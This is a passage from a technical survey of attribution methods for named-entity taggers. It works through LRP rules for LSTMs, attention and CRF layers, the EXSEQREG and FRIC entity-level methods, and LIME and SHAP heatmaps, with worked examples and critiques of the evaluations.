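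For a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the epsilon rule with a negligible ε gives the same scores as gradient times input. The methods differ at curved functions such as tanh, where LRP passes all the relevance to the function's single input. Tanh flattens out near 1, so at an input of 3 its output is 0.995 but its slope is only 0.01. Gradient times input therefore gives that input a score of 0.03, while LRP gives it 0.995.

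In a transformer such as BERT, most layers process each token separately. Relevance can move from "Ford" to "at" only in the attention layers, so the rule for those layers largely determines how much colour the context tokens get.

### First use on text

Arras and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to text, in 2016. They compared it with the squared gradient norm on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 80.19% accuracy. In a post about space, LRP gave the word "ride" strongly negative relevance for topics other than motorcycles. The gradient method gave it a weakly positive score, because squares can't be negative.

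They also deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero. When they deleted the most relevant words first in correctly classified posts, accuracy fell faster with LRP than with the gradient method. In misclassified posts, they first deleted the words with the lowest LRP scores for the true topic, and accuracy rose. A developer could use negative scores in the same way when a tagger misses a name. If the correct tag is the target, the words with negative scores, shown in blue, may have caused the error.

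### Gates in recurrent networks

The tagger of Lample and colleagues contains an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers, called signals, to control how much enters, stays in or leaves the memory. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, the product is 0.4, and LRP needs a rule for dividing the product's relevance between the gate and the signal.

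In their 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect, because a gate near 0 makes the product small, so little relevance reaches the product from above. They tried the rule on an LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With "very negative" as the target, "n't" was blue before "waste" and red before "worth", so the score of a negation depended on what it negated. LRP with this gate rule was also among the best methods on the subject–verb agreement tests in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018).

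Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared the signal-takes-all rule with three rules that give the gate a share of the relevance, including one that splits it equally. They tested the rules by removing up to five words from each of 1,849 review sentences. Signal-takes-all found the most influential words about as well as leave-one-out did, while the other three did little better than chance.

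They also trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to subtract one number in a sequence from another. The first number's relevance score should rise with its value, and the second's should fall. Only gradient times input and the signal-takes-all version of LRP met this test. Leave-one-out placed 25.4% of its relevance on the two numbers that mattered, so it is an imperfect standard for judging other methods.

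The signal-takes-all rule fails when a network uses a gate to store information. Arras and colleagues trained a modified LSTM to predict the final reward in a game where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The LSTM used the moneybag to open the gate that let coins into its memory. With the signal-takes-all rule, LRP gave the moneybag no relevance, though two of the rules that give the gate a share of the relevance did assign some to the moneybag. If "at" mainly opened a gate for the name that follows, a tagger's heatmap could likewise leave "at" white even though the tagger relied on it.

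### Rules for attention

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that the original LRP does not apply directly to attention layers. In such a layer, each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. With these lists as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

where d is the length of a key. To update "Ford", the layer compares its query with the key of every token. The softmax turns the results into attention weights A that add up to 1, and the output O for "Ford" is the weighted sum of the values. Both the weights and the values depend on the words, so LRP has to divide relevance between them.

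CP-LRP, which Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. All relevance passes through the values, much as it passes through the signal in an LSTM. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this ignores part of the computation. If "Ford" attends strongly to "at", CP-LRP credits "at" only for the value it supplies. AttnLRP also credits it for attracting the attention. It adds these rules:

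- products: each of the two factors receives half of the relevance;
- softmax: score i receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where xᵢ is the score before the softmax, sᵢ is the resulting weight, and Rᵢ is the relevance that has reached this weight;
- normalisation (layers that rescale each token's numbers to a standard size): relevance passes through unchanged.

Normalisation needs its own rule because the usual linear approximation would assign almost all the relevance to a hidden bias term.

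The softmax rule does not preserve total relevance. Suppose two attention scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and these weights have received relevance of 0.5 and 0.1. The first score then receives 2 × (0.5 − 0.88 × 0.6) = −0.06 and the second receives 0. The total falls from 0.6 to −0.06, and a hidden bias absorbs the difference. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are 0, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. The scores in an AttnLRP heatmap therefore need not add up to the target score.

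### Tests of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method on image classification, film reviews, next-word prediction and question answering. For the first three tasks, they replaced parts of the input step by step, once starting with the least relevant parts and once with the most relevant. The score is the area between the two curves, and higher is better. For question answering on SQuAD v2, they measured how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer.

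| Model and task | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Integrated gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet pictures | 6.19 | 2.53 | 1.54 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB film reviews | 2.50 | 1.72 | 1.23 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | 10.93 | 7.85 | 4.05 | −0.07 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

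AttnLRP had the highest score on every task, although a method that combines attention weights with gradients tied with it on Flan-T5-XL and scored 9.79 on Wikipedia. Its advantage on pictures comes mostly from a less noisy rule for weighted sums, since CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same rule.

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the SQuAD figures measure plausibility, because a model can also rely on words outside the answer. The lead over CP-LRP on SQuAD was large for Mixtral, which has additional softmax layers, and small for Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention. BERT also has only standard attention, so a BERT tagger may gain little from the extra rules. Of the five tests, next-word prediction is the closest to tagging because its target is also a score at one position. However, LLaMA 2 can use only the words before that position, whereas a BERT tagger can use the whole sentence.

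### Same function, different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rule of splitting products in half violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanations.

Their example is the product of 2, 3 and 4. One network multiplies 2 by 3 first and then multiplies the result by 4. The other multiplies 3 by 4 first. Both return 24, and the rule starts by dividing this total in half:

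| Order of multiplication | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The number multiplied in last gets half of the total. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both networks, because setting any of them to 0 makes the product 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives each number 8 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found that the original LRP violates the requirement when a network's ReLUs are rearranged.

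To see how much this matters in a trained model, You and colleagues built two small attention networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights, but one computed (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), which are equal because the softmax was left out. The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be invariant and still be bad at predicting the effect of removing an input.

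In a BERT tagger, the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order, so they cannot be regrouped this way. But the half-and-half split is still open to objection because it is a convention, and a different split would give the same tagger a different heatmap.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. also suspect the softmax rule, for two reasons. First, when all attention scores are equal, the weights are equal too, and LRP may spread relevance over words that contributed nothing. This is doubtful for AttnLRP, whose formula passes on no relevance when the scores are 0. Second, and more convincingly, the rule relies on the slope of the softmax at the current input, and that slope can poorly predict what happens when a word is removed entirely.

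They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax, on BERT models that classify the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB). The table gives the average correlation with leave-one-out scores and a deletion score, which again compares removing the least relevant words first with removing the most relevant first.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDB |
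|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores everything else in the network.

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on single sentences (SST), but not on whole reviews (IMDB). On SST, however, AttnLRP has better deletion scores than CP-LRP. On IMDB, both variants have far better deletion scores than leave-one-out itself, possibly because long reviews often repeat an opinion and leave-one-out can miss repeated evidence. Low agreement with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful.

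You and colleagues then bypassed the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.55 when they bypassed it in the last six layers, but only to 0.29 when they bypassed it in the first six. They conclude that the softmax rule lowers the correlation mainly in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly. Bypassing the softmax in the last three layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21, and the best result, 0.30, came from bypassing it in the first seven to nine.

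A mask token would be a better way to hide words if the experiment were repeated on an entity tagger. You et al. hid a token by blocking all attention to it, which is enough for a classifier that makes its prediction at another position. But a tagger predicts B-ORG at the position of "Ford" itself, and the embedding of "Ford" reaches that position without attention, through the residual connections, which carry each token's vector from layer to layer. Blocking attention would therefore not hide the name from the tagger.

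The speed argument for LRP is also weaker for taggers. A tagger predicts the tags of all tokens in each run, so masking each word of a 20-word sentence once gives leave-one-out scores for every tag. LRP needs a separate backward pass for each tag.

### What a CRF layer adds

The transition scores of a CRF layer are learned constants that don't depend on the words, so in LRP they would behave like a bias.

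Suppose the encoder scores "Ford" 5.2 for I-ORG and 5.0 for B-ORG. The previous tag is O, and the transition scores are −8.0 from O to I-ORG and 0.5 from O to B-ORG. If the rest of the sequence contributes equally in both cases, B-ORG wins by 5.5 − (−2.8) = 8.3. The encoder contributes −0.2 to this margin and the transitions contribute 8.5. LRP can distribute only the −0.2 among the words, so the heatmap would be almost white. This would be accurate, because the tagger chose B over I based on the tagging scheme. For B-ORG against B-PER, the transition scores would probably be similar, so most of the margin would come from the encoder.

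Yang, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2023), in *Relevance Propagation through Deep Conditional Random Fields*, extend LRP to the deep mean field network, a CRF expressed as neural network layers with softmax functions between them. Their method includes rules for these softmax layers. They tested it on fake news detection by deleting and inserting the most relevant parts of the input, and it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

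The CRF in a typical tagger picks the highest-scoring tag sequence, with no intermediate softmax layers for these rules to handle. A rule from the 2016 paper by Arras and colleagues looks more suitable. When a layer keeps only the largest of several numbers, the rule passes all the relevance to that number. In a tagger, the relevance would follow the highest-scoring sequence, but it would explain all the tags in the sentence at once. A margin like the one above narrows the explanation to one token.

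### No published heatmaps for entity taggers

Nobody appears to have published LRP heatmaps for an entity tagger, although the method could be applied at least to taggers without a CRF layer. A BERT tagger has the same encoder as the BERT classifiers that You et al. explained, so it could use the same propagation rules, and only the starting score would change.

The nearest work is *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network models* (Chawla, Sahu and Anand, 2017). Its taggers read each sentence in both directions, so the final vector for a name has one part from the words on its left and another from the words on its right, and a tag's score is the sum of the two parts' contributions. The epsilon rule would divide the score the same way at the last layer and then continue down to the embeddings.

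Chawla and colleagues stop there and use erasure instead. For a context word on the left, they compare the left contribution to the correct tag with the average left contribution to the wrong tags. They then replace the word's embedding with a random one, measure how much the comparison changes, and average this over the test set. On CoNLL-2003, "captain" scored highest for persons and "city" for locations. "Agency" was more weakly linked to organisations, which they attribute to how often it also occurs near persons and places. They judged these scores by intuition and word counts, so their results are evidence of plausibility. An LRP heatmap of the same taggers could at least be compared with the erasure scores word by word.

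## EXSEQREG and FRIC: explaining a whole entity instead of one token

Most of the methods described so far explain one tag at one token, but readers usually want to know why a whole name got its type. In the Turkish sentence "Henüz Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu'nda oynamamıştı" ("She had not played at the Ali Sami Yen Stadium yet"), the stadium's name covers four tokens, so its IOBES tags are B-LOC, I-LOC, I-LOC and E-LOC. A token-by-token method produces four heatmaps for this name, with no obvious way to combine them.

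Each of the four also mixes the entity's type with the token's position in the name. E-LOC, for example, means that the name is a place and that it ends at this token. If masking a word shifts the tagger's prediction toward the name continuing, the E-LOC score falls, even though the tagger's confidence that the name is a place hasn't changed.

The tags also depend on each other. These are invented encoder scores for the stadium, with the person tags included because Ali is a common first name:

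| Token | Location | Organisation | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali (B) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sami (I) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Yen (I) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Stadyumu'nda (E) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 13 |

The person tag has the highest score at "Ali", but the tagger outputs B-LOC because the four tags have to agree and "Stadyumu'nda" strongly favours a location. A heatmap of the encoder's score for B-LOC at "Ali" would not show this. Güngör and colleagues similarly object to an earlier version of LIME for entity taggers, which explains each token's tag separately.

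AllenNLP's combined loss gives one target per entity, but it doesn't separate the two questions. It compares the predicted tags with all the alternatives, including those that differ only in where the name ends.

### From 28,561 tag sequences to three

EXSEQREG uses the term "region" for the positions that belong to one prediction, which here are tokens 2 to 5. With three entity types, each token has 13 possible tags: B, I, E and S for each type, plus O. Four tokens therefore have 13⁴ = 28,561 possible tag sequences.

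EXSEQREG keeps only the sequences that make the whole region a single entity or no entity at all. For four tokens, these are B-I-I-E for each of the three types and O-O-O-O. The Turkish experiments count only the three types as classes, which leaves three sequences to compare. The probability of type k is then

p(k) = exp(score(k)) / Σ exp(score(k′))

where score(k) is the sum of the encoder's scores for the tags of that type. With the totals in the table, the stadium is a location with a probability of 0.876, an organisation with 0.118 and a person with 0.006.

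The sum leaves out the CRF layer's transition scores. This probably matters little, because the three remaining sequences share a pattern and should have similar transitions. Leaving out the other sequences is a bigger concern, because one of them treats "Ali Sami Yen" as a person and the stadium as an ordinary noun. If removing a feature made the tagger switch to that reading, the three probabilities might hardly change. Güngör and colleagues leave out invalid sequences and those with several entities because the trained tagger consistently gives them very low probabilities, but that is less certain once features are missing from the input.

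### Features inside the name

Turkish and Finnish use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words. In Turkish, for example, "araba" means "car" and "arabam" means "my car". The tagger that Güngör and colleagues explain, which they introduced in *Improving Named Entity Recognition by Jointly Learning to Disambiguate Morphological Tags* (2018), uses the grammatical information in these endings. For each word, it receives all the possible grammatical analyses, such as "noun, singular, genitive", and picks the one that best fits the sentence. It combines this analysis with what it has learned from the words and their letters, and a CRF layer chooses the final tags.

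EXSEQREG removes one grammatical feature at a time from every analysis of every word in the region. In a Finnish example, the region is "Amazon Web Servicesin", which the tagger labels as a product. To score the feature "singular", EXSEQREG deletes it from the analyses of all three words, runs the tagger again and records how much the probability of each entity type changes. Here, the nominative case counts in favour of the product label, while "singular" and the genitive case count against it.

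The scores are therefore for grammatical features rather than words, so they can't colour a sentence the way the "Ford" heatmap does. EXSEQREG also never changes anything outside the name, so the surrounding words get no score, however much the tagger relies on them. In the Romanov sentence, "abdicated" would be missing from the explanation.

Even within the name, removing a feature can leave some of the evidence in place. In the Finnish word "Kiinassa" ("in China"), the ending "-ssa" means "in" and marks the inessive case. Removing the feature "inessive" leaves these letters in the tagger's input, so a low score for the feature may only mean that the letters supply the same information.

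The entity probability would work just as well with words. A developer could mask "oynamamıştı" ("had not played"), measure how far the location probability falls, and colour the word by the size of the fall. The result would be a heatmap for the whole entity that includes its context. Güngör and colleagues leave changes outside the entity to future work.

### The regression and a worked example

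After the removals, EXSEQREG fits a linear model to the changes in probability. Each run of the tagger becomes a row of a matrix C, with 1 for a feature that is present, −1 for one that EXSEQREG has removed and 0 for one that the name never had. LIME uses 0 for both of the last two cases. If ΔP lists the changes in the probability of one entity type, the scores e are the numbers that minimise

‖ΔP − Ce‖² + ‖e‖²

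The second term penalises large scores, which makes this a ridge regression. Güngör and colleagues illustrate it with a small sentiment task that has two features:

| Run | Non-emotional | Emotional | Change in probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Non-emotional" removed | −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "Emotional" removed | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let a be the score of "non-emotional" and b the score of "emotional". Setting the derivatives of the expression to zero gives two equations:

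- 4a − b = −0.4
- −a + 4b = 0.4

Adding them gives b = −a, so 5a = −0.4, which means a = −0.08 and b = 0.08. "Non-emotional" counts against the positive label and "emotional" counts for it.

The two scores have the right signs, but their sizes are odd. They are equally large, even though removing "non-emotional" changed the probability three times as much as removing "emotional" did. The leave-one-out scores would be −0.3 for "non-emotional" and 0.1 for "emotional".

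This happens because solving the same equations for any number of features gives each feature in the region a score of 0.4 times its leave-one-out score, plus a constant that is the same for all of them. In the example the constant is 0.04, so the scores are −0.12 + 0.04 = −0.08 and 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. For a given name and entity type, EXSEQREG therefore ranks the features in the same order as leave-one-out. EXSEQREG removes only one feature at a time, so it doesn't need a regression to separate the effects of words removed together, as LIME does.

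A feature whose removal changes nothing gets the constant as its score instead of 0, and the constant can give a feature with a weak effect the wrong sign. The problem shrinks as the number of features grows, because the constant falls from 20% of the summed changes with two features to about 5% with ten.

### Rankings for Finnish and Turkish

Güngör and colleagues trained one tagger for each language and scored every entity in the data. The Finnish data contain 25,578 regions, with 89 features and ten classes. The Turkish data contain 22,364 regions, with 181 features and three classes. They ranked the features for each entity type by their average standardised score. The printed formula can't be quite what they used, because it subtracts each feature's mean before averaging, which would give every feature an average of zero.

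For Finnish locations, the inessive ("in") ranked first, the elative ("out of") fourth, the illative ("into") fifth and the adessive ("at" or "on") seventh. For dates, the inessive and the illative ranked near the bottom, at 89th and 87th. These results fit what linguists know about Finnish. Others are harder to explain, such as active voice, a property of verbs, ranking third for organisations and fifth for persons.

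In Turkish, the feature that marks proper nouns ranked first for all three entity types. The third-person singular possessive ranked second for locations and fourth for organisations but only 169th for persons. This is expected, because the ending is common in the names of places and organisations and doesn't occur in personal names. The Turkish locative case, however, ranked 177th out of 181 for locations. This should puzzle a reader who found the Finnish ranking convincing because of its locative cases, and Güngör and colleagues don't discuss it.

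The EXSEQREG paper discusses a rare Turkish feature called "Almost", which ranked fourth in importance for locations and sixth for organisations. The feature almost never belongs to the correct analysis of a word, so it should be unimportant. The paper suggests that deleting it makes the tagger give the wrong analysis a higher probability, which lowers its confidence in the entity. If so, the high score reflects a side effect of the deletion and is little evidence of what the tagger relied on when the feature was present. Mask tokens in a BERT tagger raise a similar problem.

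### Agreement with rules and with the data

For a more systematic check, Güngör and colleagues compared the Finnish rankings with FINER, a tagger whose rules linguists wrote by hand. One FINER rule looks for a singular geographical name in the inessive, illative or elative, and so matches "Kiinassa". A feature counted as relevant to an entity type if a chain of rules led from the type to the feature. The comparison covered 19 features and the five most frequent types:

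| Entity type | Precision | Recall | Share of features relevant under FINER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100% | 58% | 63% |
| Organisation | 80% | 40% | 53% |
| Person | 57% | 50% | 42% |
| Product | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Time | 13% | 33% | 16% |

Precision is the share of features EXSEQREG identified as important that are also relevant under FINER, and recall is the share of FINER's relevant features that EXSEQREG identified as important. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the precision expected from picking features at random. EXSEQREG's precision was clearly above this baseline for locations and organisations, somewhat above it for persons, and below it for products and times.

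The paper reports an overall precision of 45% and recall of 42%, but the counts for the five types give 54.5% and 43.9%. Random picking would have a precision of 43%, so agreement is modest with either set of figures. Güngör and colleagues attribute the low recall partly to common features such as the genitive and the plural, which occur in so many basic rules that they count as relevant to every type.

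Their other comparison uses mutual information, which measures how strongly the presence of a feature is associated with the entity type. It is calculated from counts in the data, without a tagger. For each type, they compared the ten most important features under EXSEQREG with the ten that had the highest mutual information. The two lists shared three to seven features for Finnish and four to six for Turkish. This is well above chance, since two random lists would share about one feature in Finnish and fewer in Turkish.

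Some of the shared features rank very low, such as the Turkish locative for locations. The comparison must therefore have used the size of the scores, not their signs, although the paper describes the list as the ten highest. That is reasonable because mutual information has no sign, but a feature can then count as a match even when EXSEQREG gives it the wrong sign.

Neither comparison tests faithfulness. FINER's rules reflect what linguists consider important, and mutual information reflects what is in the data. If the neural tagger had learned something else, a faithful explanation would disagree with both.

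### The retraining test

Güngör and colleagues also ran an experiment on Finnish locations. They took the two top-ranked features, the inessive and the genitive, and eight others drawn at random from outside the top ten and bottom ten. They deleted one feature at a time from the whole dataset, trained a new tagger twice without it, and averaged the two results. They expected the taggers without a top-ranked feature to do worst.

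The table shows the result without a lower-ranked feature minus the result without the top-ranked one. The differences are in percentage points and averaged over the eight lower-ranked features. Positive numbers would support the ranking.

| Top-ranked feature | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Range for F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inessive | 0.31 | −2.73 | −1.31 | −3.07 to −0.21 |
| Genitive | −2.34 | 0.14 | −1.07 | −2.83 to 0.03 |

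Contrary to what they expected, deleting a top-ranked feature lowered the tagger's F-measure less, on average, than deleting a lower-ranked one. The difference was 1.31 points for the inessive and 1.07 for the genitive. For the inessive, all eight comparisons went in this direction.

Güngör and colleagues suggest that the top-ranked features are common and usually occur with others that can replace them, while the lower-ranked features are rarer and have fewer such substitutes. Their explanation for the top-ranked features is plausible, especially as the case endings are still visible in the letters. The explanation for the lower-ranked ones is less convincing. A rare feature affects few names, so losing it should barely change the F-measure even if nothing can replace it.

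Chance is a simpler explanation. Neural networks trained on the same data can easily differ by a point, and each average here comes from only two runs. The eight comparisons for the inessive aren't independent evidence either, because they all use the same pair of runs without the inessive. If that pair happened to score well, all eight differences would shift in the same direction. The comparison also doesn't include a tagger trained with every feature, so we don't know whether any of the deletions substantially hurt performance.

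More runs would reduce the noise, but they would still not test the explanations. Suppose the first tagger relied heavily on the feature "inessive" to recognise "Kiinassa" as a place. Without the feature, that tagger might miss the name. A tagger trained without the feature can learn that "-ssa" often ends a place name, and it may do just as well. Its success would show that the data contain a substitute for the feature, but the first tagger may never have used that substitute. Other researchers use retraining to compare explanation methods, and it always has this difficulty.

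Güngör and colleagues come close to making this argument. They considered building a tagger that gives more weight to the top-ranked features, but decided against it because the scores apply only to the model they came from.

A test of the ranking should therefore keep the original tagger. It could remove the inessive from every name in new text, then do the same with an equally common low-ranked feature, and check whether removing the inessive changes more location labels. Removing several features at once would be a harder test, because the scores come from removing one at a time. It would also show how much it matters that EXSEQREG treats the features as independent, which Güngör and colleagues list as a limitation.

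### FRIC and scores for relations between words

Tuan-Nguyen and Le published FRIC, another method for explaining whole entities, in *Neural Computing and Applications* in 2025. Their 2026 paper, *Faithful explanation of semantic role labelling with dependency and constituency feature importance*, deals with a related task. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, so its predictions also cover spans of several words.

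In that paper, Tuan-Nguyen and Le score the grammatical relations between pairs of words, not the words themselves. They alter the model's internal representation of one relation at a time, without changing the text, and measure how strongly and in which direction the prediction for a span changes. For an entity tagger, this method could score the link between "Romanov" and "abdicated". A word heatmap can colour both words but can't show that the tagger relied on the connection between them.

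Tuan-Nguyen and Le had no human labels for which relations are important, so they tested whether their scores match how the model responds when they disturb the grammar. They report consistent patterns in biomedical and general text. This comes closer to testing faithfulness than comparing the scores with linguists' rules would, because it measures the model's own behaviour. How much it proves depends on how different the test disturbances are from those that produced the scores.

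## LIME and SHAP heatmaps for Chinese medical text

Leave-one-out scoring and EXSEQREG remove one thing at a time, so they can miss evidence that occurs twice. LIME and SHAP hide words in many combinations and calculate each word's score from all the results. Both need only the tagger's output probabilities, whatever its architecture. *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) merges LIME and SHAP scores into one heatmap for Chinese texts about atopic dermatitis, a chronic inflammatory skin disease.

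### How LIME scores a word

Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model around a single prediction. For one tag at one token, it takes four steps:

1. Make many copies of the sentence, each with a random selection of words masked.
2. Run the tagger on every copy and record the probability of the tag.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
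4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the words still visible.

Let zᵢ be 1 if word i is visible in a copy and 0 if it is masked. The linear model is

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

and LIME chooses the numbers φ that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the tagger's probability for a copy, π(z) is the copy's weight, and the sum covers all copies. The coefficient φᵢ is the score of word i.

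Suppose we mask only "at" and "Ford" in the sentence "Maria Lopez works at Ford in Detroit". The first three probabilities below come from the earlier example, and all four are invented.

| Masked words | Probability of B-ORG at "Ford" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.92 |
| at | 0.80 |
| Ford | 0.40 |
| at, Ford | 0.10 |

No linear model fits all four numbers, because masking "at" lowers the model's output by 0.12 when "Ford" is visible and by 0.30 when it is not. LIME's approximation therefore depends on the weights. With weights of 1 for the full sentence, 0.5 for each copy with one masked word and 0.1 for the copy with two, "Ford" scores 0.56 and "at" scores 0.16. With four equal weights, the scores are 0.61 and 0.21. As the weight of the copy with two masked words approaches zero, the scores approach the leave-one-out values of 0.52 and 0.12.

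In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Garreau (2020) proves that LIME gives large coefficients to words that are pivotal for a prediction, at least for some simple models. But some settings can cancel out the score of a word that matters. Garreau also shows that LIME's scores are linear in the model's output. For a tagger, this means that subtracting a word's B-PER score from its B-ORG score, both calculated on the same perturbed copies of the text, gives the word's score for the difference between the two probabilities.

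### How SHAP scores a word

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the n words, and the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all subsets of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the tagger's probability when only the words in S are visible. The score is therefore the average effect of adding the word.

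With two words, each subset has a weight of one half:

- "Ford": ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.92 − 0.40) = 0.61
- "at": ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.92 − 0.80) = 0.21

The scores add up to 0.82, the difference between 0.92 with both words and 0.10 with neither. This property of SHAP is called local accuracy and corresponds to completeness in integrated gradients. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies it as the difference between SHAP and the original LIME. The weighted LIME fit above predicts 0.93 for the full sentence, not 0.92. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Shapley values are the only additive scores that have local accuracy and two other properties, missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency (a feature's score can't fall if its contribution grows).

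*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) describes both LIME and SHAP as linear models fitted to altered copies of the input. LIME weights the copies by a rule of thumb, while SHAP derives the weights from Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, the common version, also assumes that the features are independent, even though the words in a sentence depend on each other.

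SHAP's scores are unique but not necessarily faithful. Half of the weight in the Shapley formula goes to subsets with fewer than half of the other words, so the scores depend heavily on how the tagger reacts to badly damaged sentences. How much LIME shares this problem depends on its weights. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces words with fluent alternatives instead of deleting them, and beats standard LIME by 34–135% in ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality, on sentiment, toxicity and syntax tasks. The size of the improvement suggests that broken text substantially distorts the scores, though nobody has shown the same gain for entity tagging.

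### The cost of explaining every tag

An exact Shapley calculation needs a copy of the sentence for every combination of visible and masked words, or about a million copies for a 20-word sentence. Zia and Malik call the calculation intractable beyond a few tokens. SHAP software therefore uses a sample of the combinations, as LIME does.

Explaining a tagger's output takes more work than explaining a single label, because each tag needs its own explanation. *xDBTagger* reduces this work by skipping tokens with the tag O. In its example query, "Who is the director of the series House of Cards produced by Netflix?", 7 of the 13 words have other tags. If LIME uses 1,000 copies per explanation, the query takes 7,000 runs of the tagger instead of 13,000. In entity tagging, however, this method leaves missed names unexplained, because the tagger gave them the tag O.

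The masked copies don't depend on the tag, so a developer could reduce computation, as with leave-one-out scores, by running the same 1,000 copies once, storing all the probabilities and repeating only the linear fit for each tag.

### Earlier versions for entity taggers

In 2018, Villarroya, at the University of Amsterdam, adapted LIME to entity taggers. Güngör and colleagues object to this token-by-token version. In 2024, Grundetjern and colleagues introduced NEF, a LIME-based framework that includes a Misspelling Robustness Score. Hedhili and Tiba combined LIME and SHAP for a BERT tagger, giving each method a fixed weight. According to Li and colleagues, NEF makes models much more robust to noise, and the combined method improves local accuracy and global consistency.

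Their own method replaces the fixed weights with weights that depend on how LIME and SHAP perform. They built a dataset from 141 Chinese research articles, clinical guidelines and anonymised hospital records, and dermatologists helped label it. It contains 1,219 samples, 76,081 tokens and 5,521 entities of 13 types, such as diseases, lesion sites, allergens and climatic factors.

### Stability scores

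To measure stability, Li and colleagues make small changes to the input, calculate a new explanation and compare it with the original. They don't specify the changes. They also calculate three boundary scores, which are higher when the explanation puts more weight on the first and last tokens of an entity.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: rank correlation | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Stability: cosine similarity | 0.860 | 0.857 |
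| Stability: variance score | 0.671 | 0.629 |
| Boundary: share of the entity's weight on its first and last tokens | 0.628 | 0.681 |
| Boundary: average weight of boundary tokens minus that of inner tokens | 0.275 | 0.500 |
| Boundary: average weight of all the entity's tokens | 1.135 | 1.284 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 when the tokens keep their order. Samples in this dataset average 62 tokens. At that length, a correlation of 0.903 means a typical token moves about eight places in the ranking, and 0.879 means about nine. This may be harmless if the tokens that move are nearly white. But the measure weights all ranks equally, so swapping the two darkest tokens would lower the correlation by only 0.00005, although a reader would notice the change at once.

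Cosine similarity gives more influence to tokens with large scores, and on this measure LIME and SHAP are practically tied.

The variance score does not measure how steady the token scores are, as Li and colleagues intend it to. They divide the variance of each token's score by the largest variance in the text, average the results and subtract the average from 1. Because of the division, the result would be the same if every score fluctuated ten times as much. If all tokens fluctuated equally, however slightly, the result would be 0. LIME's lead on this measure is therefore no evidence that its scores are steadier, but it does put LIME ahead overall. LIME averages 0.804 across the three stability measures and SHAP averages 0.796, whereas without the variance score SHAP leads by 0.880 to 0.870.

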